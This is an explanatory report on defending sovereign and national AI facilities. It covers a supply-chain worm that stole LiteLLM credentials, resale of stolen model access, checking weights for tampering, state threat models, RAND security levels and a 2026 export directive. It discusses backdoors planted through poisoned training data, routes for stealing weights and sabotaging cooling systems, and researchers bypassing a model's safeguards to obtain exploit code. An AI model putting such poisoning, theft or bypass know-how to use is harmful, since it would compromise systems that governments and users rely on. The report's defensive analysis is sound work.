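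The two men arrested in Perth in August face 14 charges between them. Police said these were the first arrests in the investigation, and an FBI official said the bureau was looking at other people in several countries. One of the two had told KrebsOnSecurity in July that someone else took over as the group's leader just before the LiteLLM attack. That claim serves his own interest, and no court has tested it. Other people did have the means to continue, because in May the group had offered $1,000 for the largest supply chain attack anyone could carry out with its worm. It also said it would buy useful access from the contestants.

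Google probably protected more victims than the arrests did. One of its analysts had infiltrated the group, and Google gained access to the server where the hackers kept stolen credentials. Contacting every victim would have taken too long, so Google sent hundreds of notices to cloud providers such as AWS and Microsoft, according to РБК-Україна's *Черв'як Shai-Hulud та вигадки ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of WIRED's reporting. The providers could then cancel stolen tokens before anyone used them for extortion. For some victims, the first sign of the theft may have been a key that stopped working.

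By then the data was spreading. TeamPCP had brought in another criminal group, ShinyHunters, to help make money from it, but in April ShinyHunters kept the data and began demanding ransoms for itself. SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal markets, saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from the campaign. Any organisation that ran the March version and never revoked its keys still needs to revoke them, regardless of the outcome of the Perth court case.

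### Stolen AI access for sale

Some stolen keys are valuable even to people with no interest in the victim, because the access they give to AI models can be resold. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, calls this theft and resale token jacking. Sysdig calls it LLMjacking and has found an underground marketplace that sells stolen access.

The buyers are often developers who want cheap access to a leading model, or who live where its maker does not offer it. They pay a reseller, which Unit 42 calls a transfer station. The reseller's software forwards their requests to the real provider with one of many stolen keys and returns the answers. The provider bills the keys' owners, who have little chance of getting the money back. Unit 42 handled cases in which a transfer station was using stolen credentials within minutes of their accidental exposure, and the charges reached nearly $1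 million before anyone stopped them.

Unit 42 expects that credentials stolen by npm worms could supply this trade for years. It doesn't show that keys from the March campaign entered the trade, and its parent company sells products to counter the problem. But LiteLLM is built to hold such keys, so anyone who ran the malicious version should treat their keys as stolen.

Revoking the stolen key may not be enough. An intruder with a developer's account can create more keys, raise the spending limit and turn off the alerts, so the owner should check for all three. If the bank caps its spending at $1,000 a day, a thief who starts on Friday evening can run up at most $4,000 by Monday morning, but the bank's chatbot stops whenever the thief uses up the day's allowance. An alert for unusual spending gives staff a chance to act before that happens. Where the provider allows it, the bank can also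 restrict a key to its own network, which makes the key useless to a reseller.

### Checking whether a model has changed

If an intruder has stolen a model's private weights, the owner can prevent further theft and warn the people affected, but cannot revoke the stolen copy, which the thief can run indefinitely. An intruder's changes to the owner's copy are easier to deal with because the owner can often detect and reverse them.

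For each place that holds weights, training data or checkpoints, the investigating team first works out whether any exposed credential allowed changes, and from what date. If one did, the team compares the hash of every file with a record that the intruder could not have edited. An intruder could replace a list of hashes kept in the same storage along with the files. If a finished model fails the comparison, the team can restore a clean copy.

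A training run that was under way during the intrusion is harder to check, because its weights were supposed to change. Suppose a ministry's run saves a checkpoint every night, and on 20 June the ministry learns that an intruder could have altered its storage since 6 June. The ministry has no record from before 6 June to compare with the checkpoints saved since then, so it has to return to the 5 June checkpoint, confirm its hash, and repeat 15 days of training.

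That restart is safe only if the data and the training program are clean too. Even a small change to the data could matter, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A log of the order in which the run read its data would show whether it had reached the altered files by 5 June. Many training programs also save checkpoints as pickle files, and loading an altered one could let the attacker back into a rebuilt cluster, so the team should open checkpoints on an isolated machine first.

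Retraining from the beginning is the only dependable remedy when no trustworthy checkpoint survives, or when the altered data or program was in use from the start. Tests and backdoor scanners can find some problems in a suspect model, but they cannot show that it is clean. But the team may not have to repeat every stage. If an intruder changed only the data the bank used to fine-tune a downloaded base model, the bank can restore the base model from its mirror and repeat the fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a new model.

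Recovery depends on having clean copies from before the compromise. The FBI recommends keeping offline, unalterable backups of important repositories and software releases. Weights, datasets, checkpoints and the records of their hashes need to be backed up the same way. These copies may need to be months old. LiteLLM discovered the October attack 147 days after its master key was exposed. If an organisation in that position could not tell from its logs when the intruder first got in, it would need a copy nearly five months old. Keeping one copy from each month for a year would cover that case, and most of the cost is storage.

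## Assessing a national AI facility as a target

Most of the attackers described so far wanted money. A foreign state that targets a national AI facility is more likely to want to copy its models and data, change a model that the government relies on, shut down the facility's computers, or gain leverage over the government in a crisis. Each aim favours different routes of attack, and some attacks would be much easier to notice than others.

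| Aim | Likely routes | How visible the attack would be |
|---|---|---|
| Copy weights and data | Remote management, software supplier, insider | Hardly visible, because the facility keeps working |
| Change a model | Software supplier, insider | Least visible, since the change may affect only certain inputs |
| Stop the computing | Physical attack in wartime, otherwise remote management or the power and cooling controls | Obvious at once, though the cause may not be |
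| Gain leverage | Access planted in advance through a supplier or remote management, or an open threat of attack | Planted access is hidden until someone uses it, while a threat is public |

### What each aim requires

Weights are worth stealing only if they are secret. If a ministry runs an open-weight model, a spy can download the same weights from Hugging Face, so the ministry's records and the questions its officials type are better targets. Stealing them requires only read access. The easiest way to get it is probably through remote management, the connections that administrators and contractors use to maintain machines from elsewhere. Planting a malicious update or bribing an administrator takes more effort but attracts less attention than an unfamiliar login.

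An adversary might want a customs model to clear certain shipments. That requires permission to change the weights, the training data or the software around the model. Suppliers and insiders are well placed to do this because their changes look like ordinary work. Officials may not notice a model backdoor for years.

Stopping the computers is the adversary's hardest aim to hide, although sabotage of a pump can look like an ordinary breakdown. An adversary that wants leverage may not need to do any damage. It can gain hidden access in peacetime and keep it for a crisis, or openly threaten the building. A supplier's home government could also order the supplier to withhold updates.

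### Clancy and Naugle's model

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model how a country builds up its AI capability and how a rival could hold it back. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their model tracks AI chips, electricity, water, datasets and skilled staff at the scale of a single server cabinet, a data centre and a whole country.

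The model is a diagram of causes and effects. More chips need more electricity and water. A shortage of either prompts investment, but new supply takes time to arrive, and growth stalls if the wait is too long. A rival could reduce these resources by bombing or hacking a data centre, putting economic pressure on its suppliers, or running information campaigns that stir up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

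The effect of an attack depends on which resource it targets. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, but its grid connection supplies only 9 megawatts, enough to run 6,000 of them. A rival that destroys 3,000 chips achieves nothing at first, because 7,000 remain and the country can still power only 6,000. Cutting the power supply by one megawatt immediately idles another 667 chips. A rival that wants quick results would therefore attack whatever is already scarce, so the defender should know which resource that is.

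For large sites, Clancy and Naugle start from estimates of chips, power and cost by the research group Epoch AI and derive the rest.

| | Project Rainier, Indiana (Anthropic and Amazon) | Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI and Oracle) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, as equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 | 471,566 | 254,674 |
| Capital cost | $24.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Direct power | 751 megawatts | 295 megawatts |
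| Power including cooling and losses | 856 megawatts | 336 megawatts |
| Peak computing | 1.89 zettaFLOPS | 1.02 zettaFLOPS |
| Cooling water | 458,110 litres an hour | 179,950 litres an hour |
| Floor space | 0.05 square kilometres | 0.03 square kilometres |

A zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations a second. The computing figures are generous because they assume 4 petaFLOPS per chip, the H100's peak for very low-precision arithmetic. Clancy and Naugle also assume that training uses 80% of capacity and that slow memory leaves only a tenth of that, so Rainier would deliver about 0.15 zettaFLOPS. They list water use in litres, but their calculation gives litres per hour at full power, or about 11 million litres a day for Rainier. They use an average rate, so a site with an unusual cooling system could need much more or less water.

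Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation, so a government can't use the diagram to determine whether losing a substation would do more damage than losing 50 engineers, or how long the damage would last. They also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that countries will compete over it.

Clancy and Naugle leave out poisoned data and compromised chip supply chains, which is the biggest limitation of their work for a defender worried about software. They mention cyberattacks and supply chain weaknesses as threats to data centres, but they measure national power by computing capacity and the number of frontier models, and sovereignty by the share of each that the country controls. If a country has 2 zettaFLOPS and controls 1.5 of them, its computing counts as 75% sovereign, even if every machine has a malicious driver.

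### Power and cooling controls

Besides its AI computers, a data centre has a computer system that runs its pumps, chillers, switchgear and backup power. The company that installed the equipment often maintains this system over a remote link, and the facility's own security team may rarely look at it. An attacker who controls it could stop the AI computers without logging in to any of them.

AI equipment leaves less time to react than older servers do. Clancy and Naugle note that racks drawing more than about 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. Suppose 200 litres of water circulate through a 100-kilowatt rack, and an intruder turns off the chillers but leaves the pumps running. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules, so the temperature rises by

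100,000 ÷ (200 × 4,200) ≈ 0.12 °C per second

The water heats up by 20 degrees in less than three minutes. Chips slow down and then shut off when they overheat, so the likely result is an outage and the loss of any training since the last checkpoint. Permanent damage is harder to cause unless the intruder can also disable the safety cut-outs.

The best-known attack on industrial controls is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while operators saw normal readings. The plant's control equipment was not connected to the internet. There is no well-known case of a similar attack on an AI data centre. A facility can prepare cheaply by installing temperature sensors that don't report through the control system, fitting cut-outs that no network command can override, and switching on the maintenance link only for scheduled work.

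### The Gulf strikes

The clearest evidence that states will attack data centres is the Iranian drone attack of 1 March 2026, which hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon attributed the Bahrain damage to a strike close to the building, while Clancy and Naugle attribute it to debris from a downed drone. According to Amazon's account in AP, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

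Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline. A customer who had spread a service across all three would have lost most of its capacity. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services in the region, and Amazon warned customers to expect a long recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

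About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and other American companies as possible targets. It then threatened to destroy the Stargate data centre in the Emirates, a $30 billion project. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran did not carry out these threats. The threats still gave Iran leverage, because it had just shown that it could hit such buildings with weapons that cost very little by comparison.

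The damaged sites were commercial, so the strikes are only indirect evidence about sovereign AI. But the strikes matter to any government that rents computing in such a region, and a national facility would be no harder to hit with a drone.

### Intrusions into national supercomputers

Supercomputing centres are the closest equivalent to national AI facilities that has a long public history. In May 2020 attackers broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. Britain's ARCHER, in Edinburgh, closed to users on 11 May, and centres in Germany and Switzerland shut off outside access within days. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that the attackers were moving between sites with stolen SSH logins and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so a login stolen at one can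 give an attacker access to others.

Three cases came to light in 2026. The largest, if it is genuine, involves the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 Chinese clients, including defence agencies. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, 2026) reports that an account called FlamingChina posted samples in February and offered more than 10 petabytes of data for sale. Several experts thought the samples looked real, but CNN, which published the story, could not verify their origin. The seller apparently got in through a compromised VPN domain and copied the data over nearly six months without anyone noticing, according to *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach* (Goel, 2026).

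That would mean an average of about 640 megabytes a second. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 26 minutes. If the centre really missed such traffic for months, it would have had no chance of noticing the theft of a single model.

An attack in late May affected parts of South Africa's Lengau supercomputer. The science minister blamed weaknesses in the ageing system, which has some components that the original vendors no longer fully support (Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*). A government that buys a large cluster but cannot afford to replace it may end up in the same position.

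The best-documented case is Fugaku, Japan's most powerful supercomputer, which the research institute Riken operates in Kobe. Jiji Press' *利用者の個人情報流出か* reports that between 10 and 13 November, intruders got into the system that manages Fugaku through a public website that displayed the machine's operating status. *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reports that they installed unauthorised software. Although contractors' access is a risk, it was a maintenance contractor who noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November. Riken confirmed the intrusion the next afternoon and shut Fugaku down at 4:30 a.m. on 14 November.

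The intruders may have taken personal details of 4,597 users, some of their research data, and credentials for computers outside Riken. Someone then tried to use those credentials, as in 2020. When Riken announced the breach, it had not confirmed any leak of research results (Qazinform's *Japan suspends Fugaku supercomputer after unauthorized access, data leak feared*). Japan still lost the use of Fugaku, its leading machine, because Riken had to stop it to investigate.

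No published account of these intrusions describes a supply chain attack. The attackers reportedly used stolen logins, weaknesses in old software, a VPN and a public website. All the confirmed destruction of data centres described here was physical, and there is almost no public evidence of a supply chain attack on a sovereign AI site. Supply chain attacks have hit governments, including nine American agencies in the SolarWinds case and the European Commission during TeamPCP's campaign, but neither case is known to have involved a national AI facility.

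This record probably understates the danger, because a government can keep a malicious update secret or fail to detect it, whereas it cannot hide a burning building. Many national security experts told the American research organisation RAND (2024) that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. But secrecy can be used to support almost any claim about hidden attacks. Defenders can reasonably treat an attack through a supplier as likely because such attacks have worked against other government systems, without claiming that one has already worked against a national AI facility.

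### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND gathered those views for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gives defenders a common scale. The report sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their money, skills, staff and existing access. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches SL3, for example, if it can probably stop OC3 attackers.

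| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for handling weights, an inventory of all software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, SLSA level 3 for all software |
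| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, software written internally or by an extremely reliable source |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including malicious suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, eavesdropping and military takeover. Some cost little, such as using a $180 USB cable to control a computer remotely. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. An attacker could still get into a facility with excellent encryption through a contractor's unmonitored connection.

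The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

The levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out tampering with models and loss of service. Many of the controls against theft would also make tampering harder, but a facility at SL4 could still lose its cooling for a week. The level is a poor measure of the risks to a facility that runs an open-weight model, because anyone can already download the weights.

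### What others have built on the levels

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, wants companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It also broadens the goal beyond preventing theft to include protecting models from tampering and keeping them available.

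The draft puts development and training on a network with no outside connections. The weights are kept in smaller enclaves within that network, which run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data slows any theft that gets past the other defences. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy, rather than 26 minutes at the alleged Tianjin rate. The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks. RAND's experts had already disagreed strongly about whether such limits are worth the inconvenience.

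An isolated facility still depends on its suppliers. The draft calls for an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, inspections of components for tampering, and screening of all outside data. It says nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a capable adversary. It also says that private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host machine's processor for some protections.

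RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes an SL5 design that organisations could build today with proven technology. The difference is largely due to scope, since RAND's design is for a site that runs finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry. Such a site could work for a ministry that mainly needs to run a few sensitive models, but researchers who train new models change their software constantly and could hardly work there.

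*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to research methods, which are often harder to protect than weights. A limit on outgoing data does little good when someone can give away the valuable part in a short conversation. The paper's main recommendation is that few people should know the whole of any important method.

There is very little public information about which levels real sites meet. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's co-leader Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were well below the rest. Thiergart called this a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their levels, and it is now 18 months old. It also covers companies rather than national facilities, for which there seems to be no comparable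 estimate. A government that claims a high level for its own site should be able to say who tested it.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a small country keeps all its AI computing in one building. Its 4,000 GPUs train a national-language model and run a model that helps tax inspectors decide whom to audit. Ten administrators can each change anything. One contractor maintains the cluster software and another the cooling, both through remote links that are always on. The ministry keeps a clean copy of the weights in another city but has no spare GPUs.

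The ministry wants to know what a hostile state would try in peacetime. It assumes that an intruder needs 30 days inside to copy the weights and prepare an altered audit model. For each route, it estimates the cost, the chance of success and the chance that staff detect the intrusion within those 30 days. The numbers here are invented, and a real team would use its own.

| Rank and route | Cost | Chance it works | Chance of detection | Chance of 30 days' secret access | Outage if used for sabotage | Expected days lost |
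|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software supplier | $3 million | 40% | 10% | 36% | 14 days | 5.6 |
| 2. Insider | $1 million | 40% | 30% | 28% | 7 days | 2.8 |
| 3. Remote management | $0.5 million | 50% | 60% | 20% | 14 days | 7 |
| 4. Power and cooling controls | $1 million | 40% | 100% once used | 0% | 5 days | 2 |
| 5. Physical attack | $2 million | 60% | 100% | 0% | 120 days | 72 |

The chance of secret access is the chance that the route works multiplied by the chance that nobody detects it. For the supplier, that is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The expected days lost are the chance that the route works multiplied by the length of the outage.

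The ministry ranks the routes of attack by the secret access they give, because an attacking state that does not want a war values that most. The last two routes, the cooling controls and a physical attack, give no access to the models. The cooling controls rank higher because sabotage there can pass for a breakdown, whereas a drone strike invites retaliation.

Cost hardly affects this ranking, since $3 million is 0.3% of the budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume for a top-priority operation. It does matter to criminals who want to steal the weights. Per million dollars, remote management gives them a 40% chance of secret access, an insider 28% and a supplier 12%, which reverses the order of the top three. In a war, secrecy matters less and the physical attack ranks first. The country would lose an expected 72 days of computing from it, about four times as many as from the other routes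 combined.

The ministry should start with remote management, even though it ranks third, because setting the contractor's link to be on only for booked work takes an afternoon. If that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 10%, the chance of secret access by this route falls to 4%. Next, the ministry can allow the cluster to connect only to listed addresses and investigate every blocked attempt. If this raises the chance of catching a malicious update within 30 days from 10% to 50%, the chance of secret access through the supplier falls from 36% to 20%.

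The insider would then rank first, at 28%. Requiring two administrators to approve any copying of weights or change to a model would make an insider attack harder, because the adversary would need to recruit both or deceive one. None of these measures would shorten the 120-day recovery from a physical attack, which depends on how soon the ministry can get new chips and a building with enough power to run them.

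## Deciding what a country should own, share or duplicate

With a second site, the ministry could run its models there while it rebuilt the first. The same money could instead buy access to stronger foreign models or a share in a regional supercomputer. Each option leaves the country dependent on somebody, so a government has to decide which dependencies it can accept.

Many governments are making this decision now. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It listed one project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by June 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

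### Five ways to get AI

The cheapest way to start is to rent a foreign model. Officials send their questions to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and get answers from some of the strongest models available, without owning any GPUs.

A government that wants its data to stay in the country can use a foreign provider's local region, meaning data centres the provider runs there. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud is an example. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, it has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and the American company Oracle operates it.

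The third choice is a national cluster that runs open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

A country can also train its own model. A group led by the Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, on 1,024 to 1,536 NVIDIA GPUs for about 73 days. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, or roughly $4.5 million to $6.7 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Keeping up with the leading companies costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for a single leading model in late 2027.

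Several countries or institutions can share a facility. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, is helping to pay for a $97.1 million health AI centre in Spain. The University of Cape Town is using a grant of about $4.2 million to build a much smaller cluster, which is meant to serve at least five African institutions by its third year.

| Choice | Who can cut off access | Who can tamper | Who applies fixes | What remains foreign |
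|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a foreign model | The provider or its government, within hours | The provider's staff and suppliers | The provider | Everything |
| Foreign provider's local region | The provider or its government, by ending the service or withholding updates | The provider's staff and suppliers, and anyone with access to the building | The provider | The model, management software and chips, and the provider's legal duties at home |
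| Own cluster with open-weight models | Nobody can recall stored weights, but suppliers can withhold chips, repairs and updates | The model's developer before release, software suppliers and the country's own staff | The country, once developers publish them | The original model, the chips and most software |
| Own trained model | Nobody can recall the model, but suppliers can withhold chips, repairs and updates | Software and data suppliers, and the country's own staff | The country, for the model as well as the software | The chips, most software and often some data |
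| Pooled regional facility | The host country, the other members or the chip supplier | Software suppliers, and staff from any member with administrator access | The joint operator | The chips and most software, and the site itself for every member except the host |

A renter gets security fixes without doing anything, but cannot refuse a change to the model. An owner can test each change first, but needs someone on duty at all hours to install urgent fixes, such as the one for LiteLLM's April flaw.

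No choice in the table removes foreign chips and software. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. NVIDIA supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

National models often have a common origin too. Of the 25 model projects with a named base model, 14 used Meta's Llama, so a hidden flaw in one Llama release could affect several governments at once. About 40% of model projects now train from scratch, which avoids inheriting such a flaw. These models are well behind the leading ones but can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout.

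### Legal control and operational control

A country may own a data centre and still be unable to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) therefore separates legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty covers ownership, jurisdiction and compliance with the law. Operational sovereignty is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to change, check that the change is safe and carry it out.

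Cruzes, a network engineer, applies this distinction mainly to power, cooling and optical networks, but it also works for software. If a government owns a cluster but a foreign contractor holds the only administrator password, the government can sue the contractor but can't install a patch without it. If the government's own engineers run a foreign open-weight model, they can isolate it, replace it or keep it running, even if they don't know exactly how its developer trained it.

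A local cloud region gives a country more legal control than operational control. Local law applies to the building, and the government can seize the machines, but it would then have to run them without the provider's engineers or updates. Foreign law may also apply. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes widespread concern about the American CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad.

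Cruzes treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, which is more useful than asking whether a project is "sovereign". For each part of the system, a buyer can ask who has each of the four abilities today, who would have it if the contract ended, and how long a replacement would take to learn the job.

### The June 2026 export directive

Foreign users of Anthropic's newest models had little control over their access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use three days earlier, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners.

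The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The directive was an export control, which governments normally use to restrict goods and technical information. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators knew of no earlier case in which a government had enforced one to restrict access to a running model. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds also lost access, because the order bound the models' supplier. Using a foreign provider's local cloud region would therefore probably not have preserved access.

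Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including an open-weight Chinese one, could do the same, and argues that such a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. This is the company's account, and the government published no criteria for outsiders to judge the decision by.

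The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos access for its foreign partners when it announced the change.

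Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it will give the government earlier access to important new models for testing.

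A ministry that could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 would have lost some capability for under three weeks, while one that had built a critical service around Fable alone would have lost that service. The order could also have covered Opus, and nobody outside Washington had a say in whether it did.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, responded to the directive in August with a strategy for countries that have no leading AI company. They argue that such countries cannot realistically keep up with the best models, so they should make sure that losing access never leaves them helpless. Their strategy has six layers:

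1. Negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce leading models, including advance notice and exemptions for allies.
2. Build enough domestic computing to run models for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure.
3. Keep an open-weight model as a fallback, with the weights stored locally.
4. Pool money and machines with other countries.
5. Train people who can test, adapt and operate models, and give them reasons to stay.
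6. Keep paying for ordinary security, such as patching and credential control.

For everyday use, they recommend two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, in addition to the open-weight fallback. In practice the producing countries are the United States and China, and many American allies would not send government data to a Chinese service. A European company such as Mistral could be the second supplier, though its models would be somewhat less capable.

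The fallback needs hardware as well as weights. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A ministry that downloads K3 but has only eight GPUs can't use its backup as intended. It should buy more hardware or choose a smaller model, then regularly move real work onto the fallback to see what breaks.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that politics could affect open-weight models. In July, the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Such a rule might remove a model from a hub or stop American clouds from running it, but it would not erase copies already in a ministry's storage. This is a good reason to store the weights domestically rather than rely on a company to host them.

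An older or weaker model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, but the gap between it and the best models can matter for other tasks. In a British and American test that month, Kimi K3 did not fully exploit any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models fully exploited about 20 on average.

A government doesn't have to settle how likely another directive like June's is, because the fallback would also help if a provider went bankrupt, raised its prices sharply or suffered a long outage. The case against a repeat is that the US government reversed the June directive within weeks and American companies earn too much abroad to want another. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked, though they admit that they are generalising from one case. They also note that Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation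 system because the United States, though an ally for decades, could deny it access to GPS.

Britain shows the limits of spending on domestic computing. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight model on its national supercomputer, Isambard-AI. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else, and a diplomatic guarantee was the only layer of the strategy that could have prevented this.

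### Whether ownership makes AI safer

Owning AI infrastructure helps protect a state from a foreign cut-off. The state can also run background checks on every administrator, using police and intelligence records that a private company can't see. It can disconnect a sensitive cluster from the internet entirely, whereas a commercial provider needs connections to serve its customers. These are strong reasons to own the machines if a ministry handles intelligence reports or a whole population's medical records.

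A large provider, however, can afford specialists that a small country can't hire. It also sees attacks on thousands of customers, so it may recognise one before it reaches a ministry, and it can patch many machines overnight. A provider would probably have replaced a machine like South Africa's ageing Lengau supercomputer.

A provider's size also makes it a bigger target. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at more than 20 organisations, including the American State Department. The customers could not have prevented this because Microsoft controlled both the key and the flawed checks.

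There seems to be no direct comparison of how often intruders get into national and commercial AI facilities. South Korea nonetheless approved a plan in March 2026 to move all public information systems to the cloud by 2030 and to let agencies favour commercial providers for stability, according to MLex's *South Korea approves plan to migrate public-sector information systems to cloud* (2026). The plan is evidence about outages more than about espionage.

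Owning AI infrastructure does not by itself protect a country from compromised packages, because a national site installs mostly the same packages as a commercial provider. The national site is better protected only if it uses its freedom to isolate machines, delay updates and approve packages, which requires staff.

A country with few security specialists should probably rent computing for ordinary office work and own a small, isolated cluster for the few models that must stay secret or keep running. Spreading those specialists across a large national facility could leave all of it badly defended.

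### What a second site protects against

A second site is good protection against a fire or a local power failure, but much weaker protection against a compromised update. Suppose a government runs two sites with identical software. In any year, each site has a 5% chance of failing for a reason of its own, such as a fire. There is also a 2% chance that a shared software compromise takes down both. A single site stays up only if it escapes both dangers, so its chance of going down is

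1 − (0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 6.9%

Both sites go down if the shared compromise happens, or if it doesn't and both have their own failures:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2%

The shared cause accounts for 2 percentage points of that 2.2%. A planner who assumed failures were independent would multiply 6.9% by itself and get about 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of nearly five. The shared cause's true share is slightly larger than this calculation suggests, because it counts two separate failures in the same year even if they happen months apart.

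Adding a third site with the same software barely helps, but changing the software at the second site does help. Suppose the two sites now share only a few components, which have a 0.5% chance of a compromise that takes down both sites. The rest of each site's software has a separate 1.5% chance of a compromise, so each site is about as risky as before.

| Arrangement | Chance that every site goes down in a year |
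|---|---|
| One site | 6.9% |
| Two sites, same software | 2.2% |
| Three sites, same software | 2.0% |
| Two sites, mostly different software | 0.9% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a shared compromise is much likelier than two separate accidents.

Running different software at each site increases the risk of theft, which matters if the government is more worried about theft than about an outage. A spy needs to get into only one site that holds the secret weights, and different software adds components that could be compromised. The chance that a software compromise reaches at least one site is 2% with identical software and about 3.5% with mostly different software. A government should use a second set of software for services that must keep running, and should copy secret weights to the second site only if a service there needs them.

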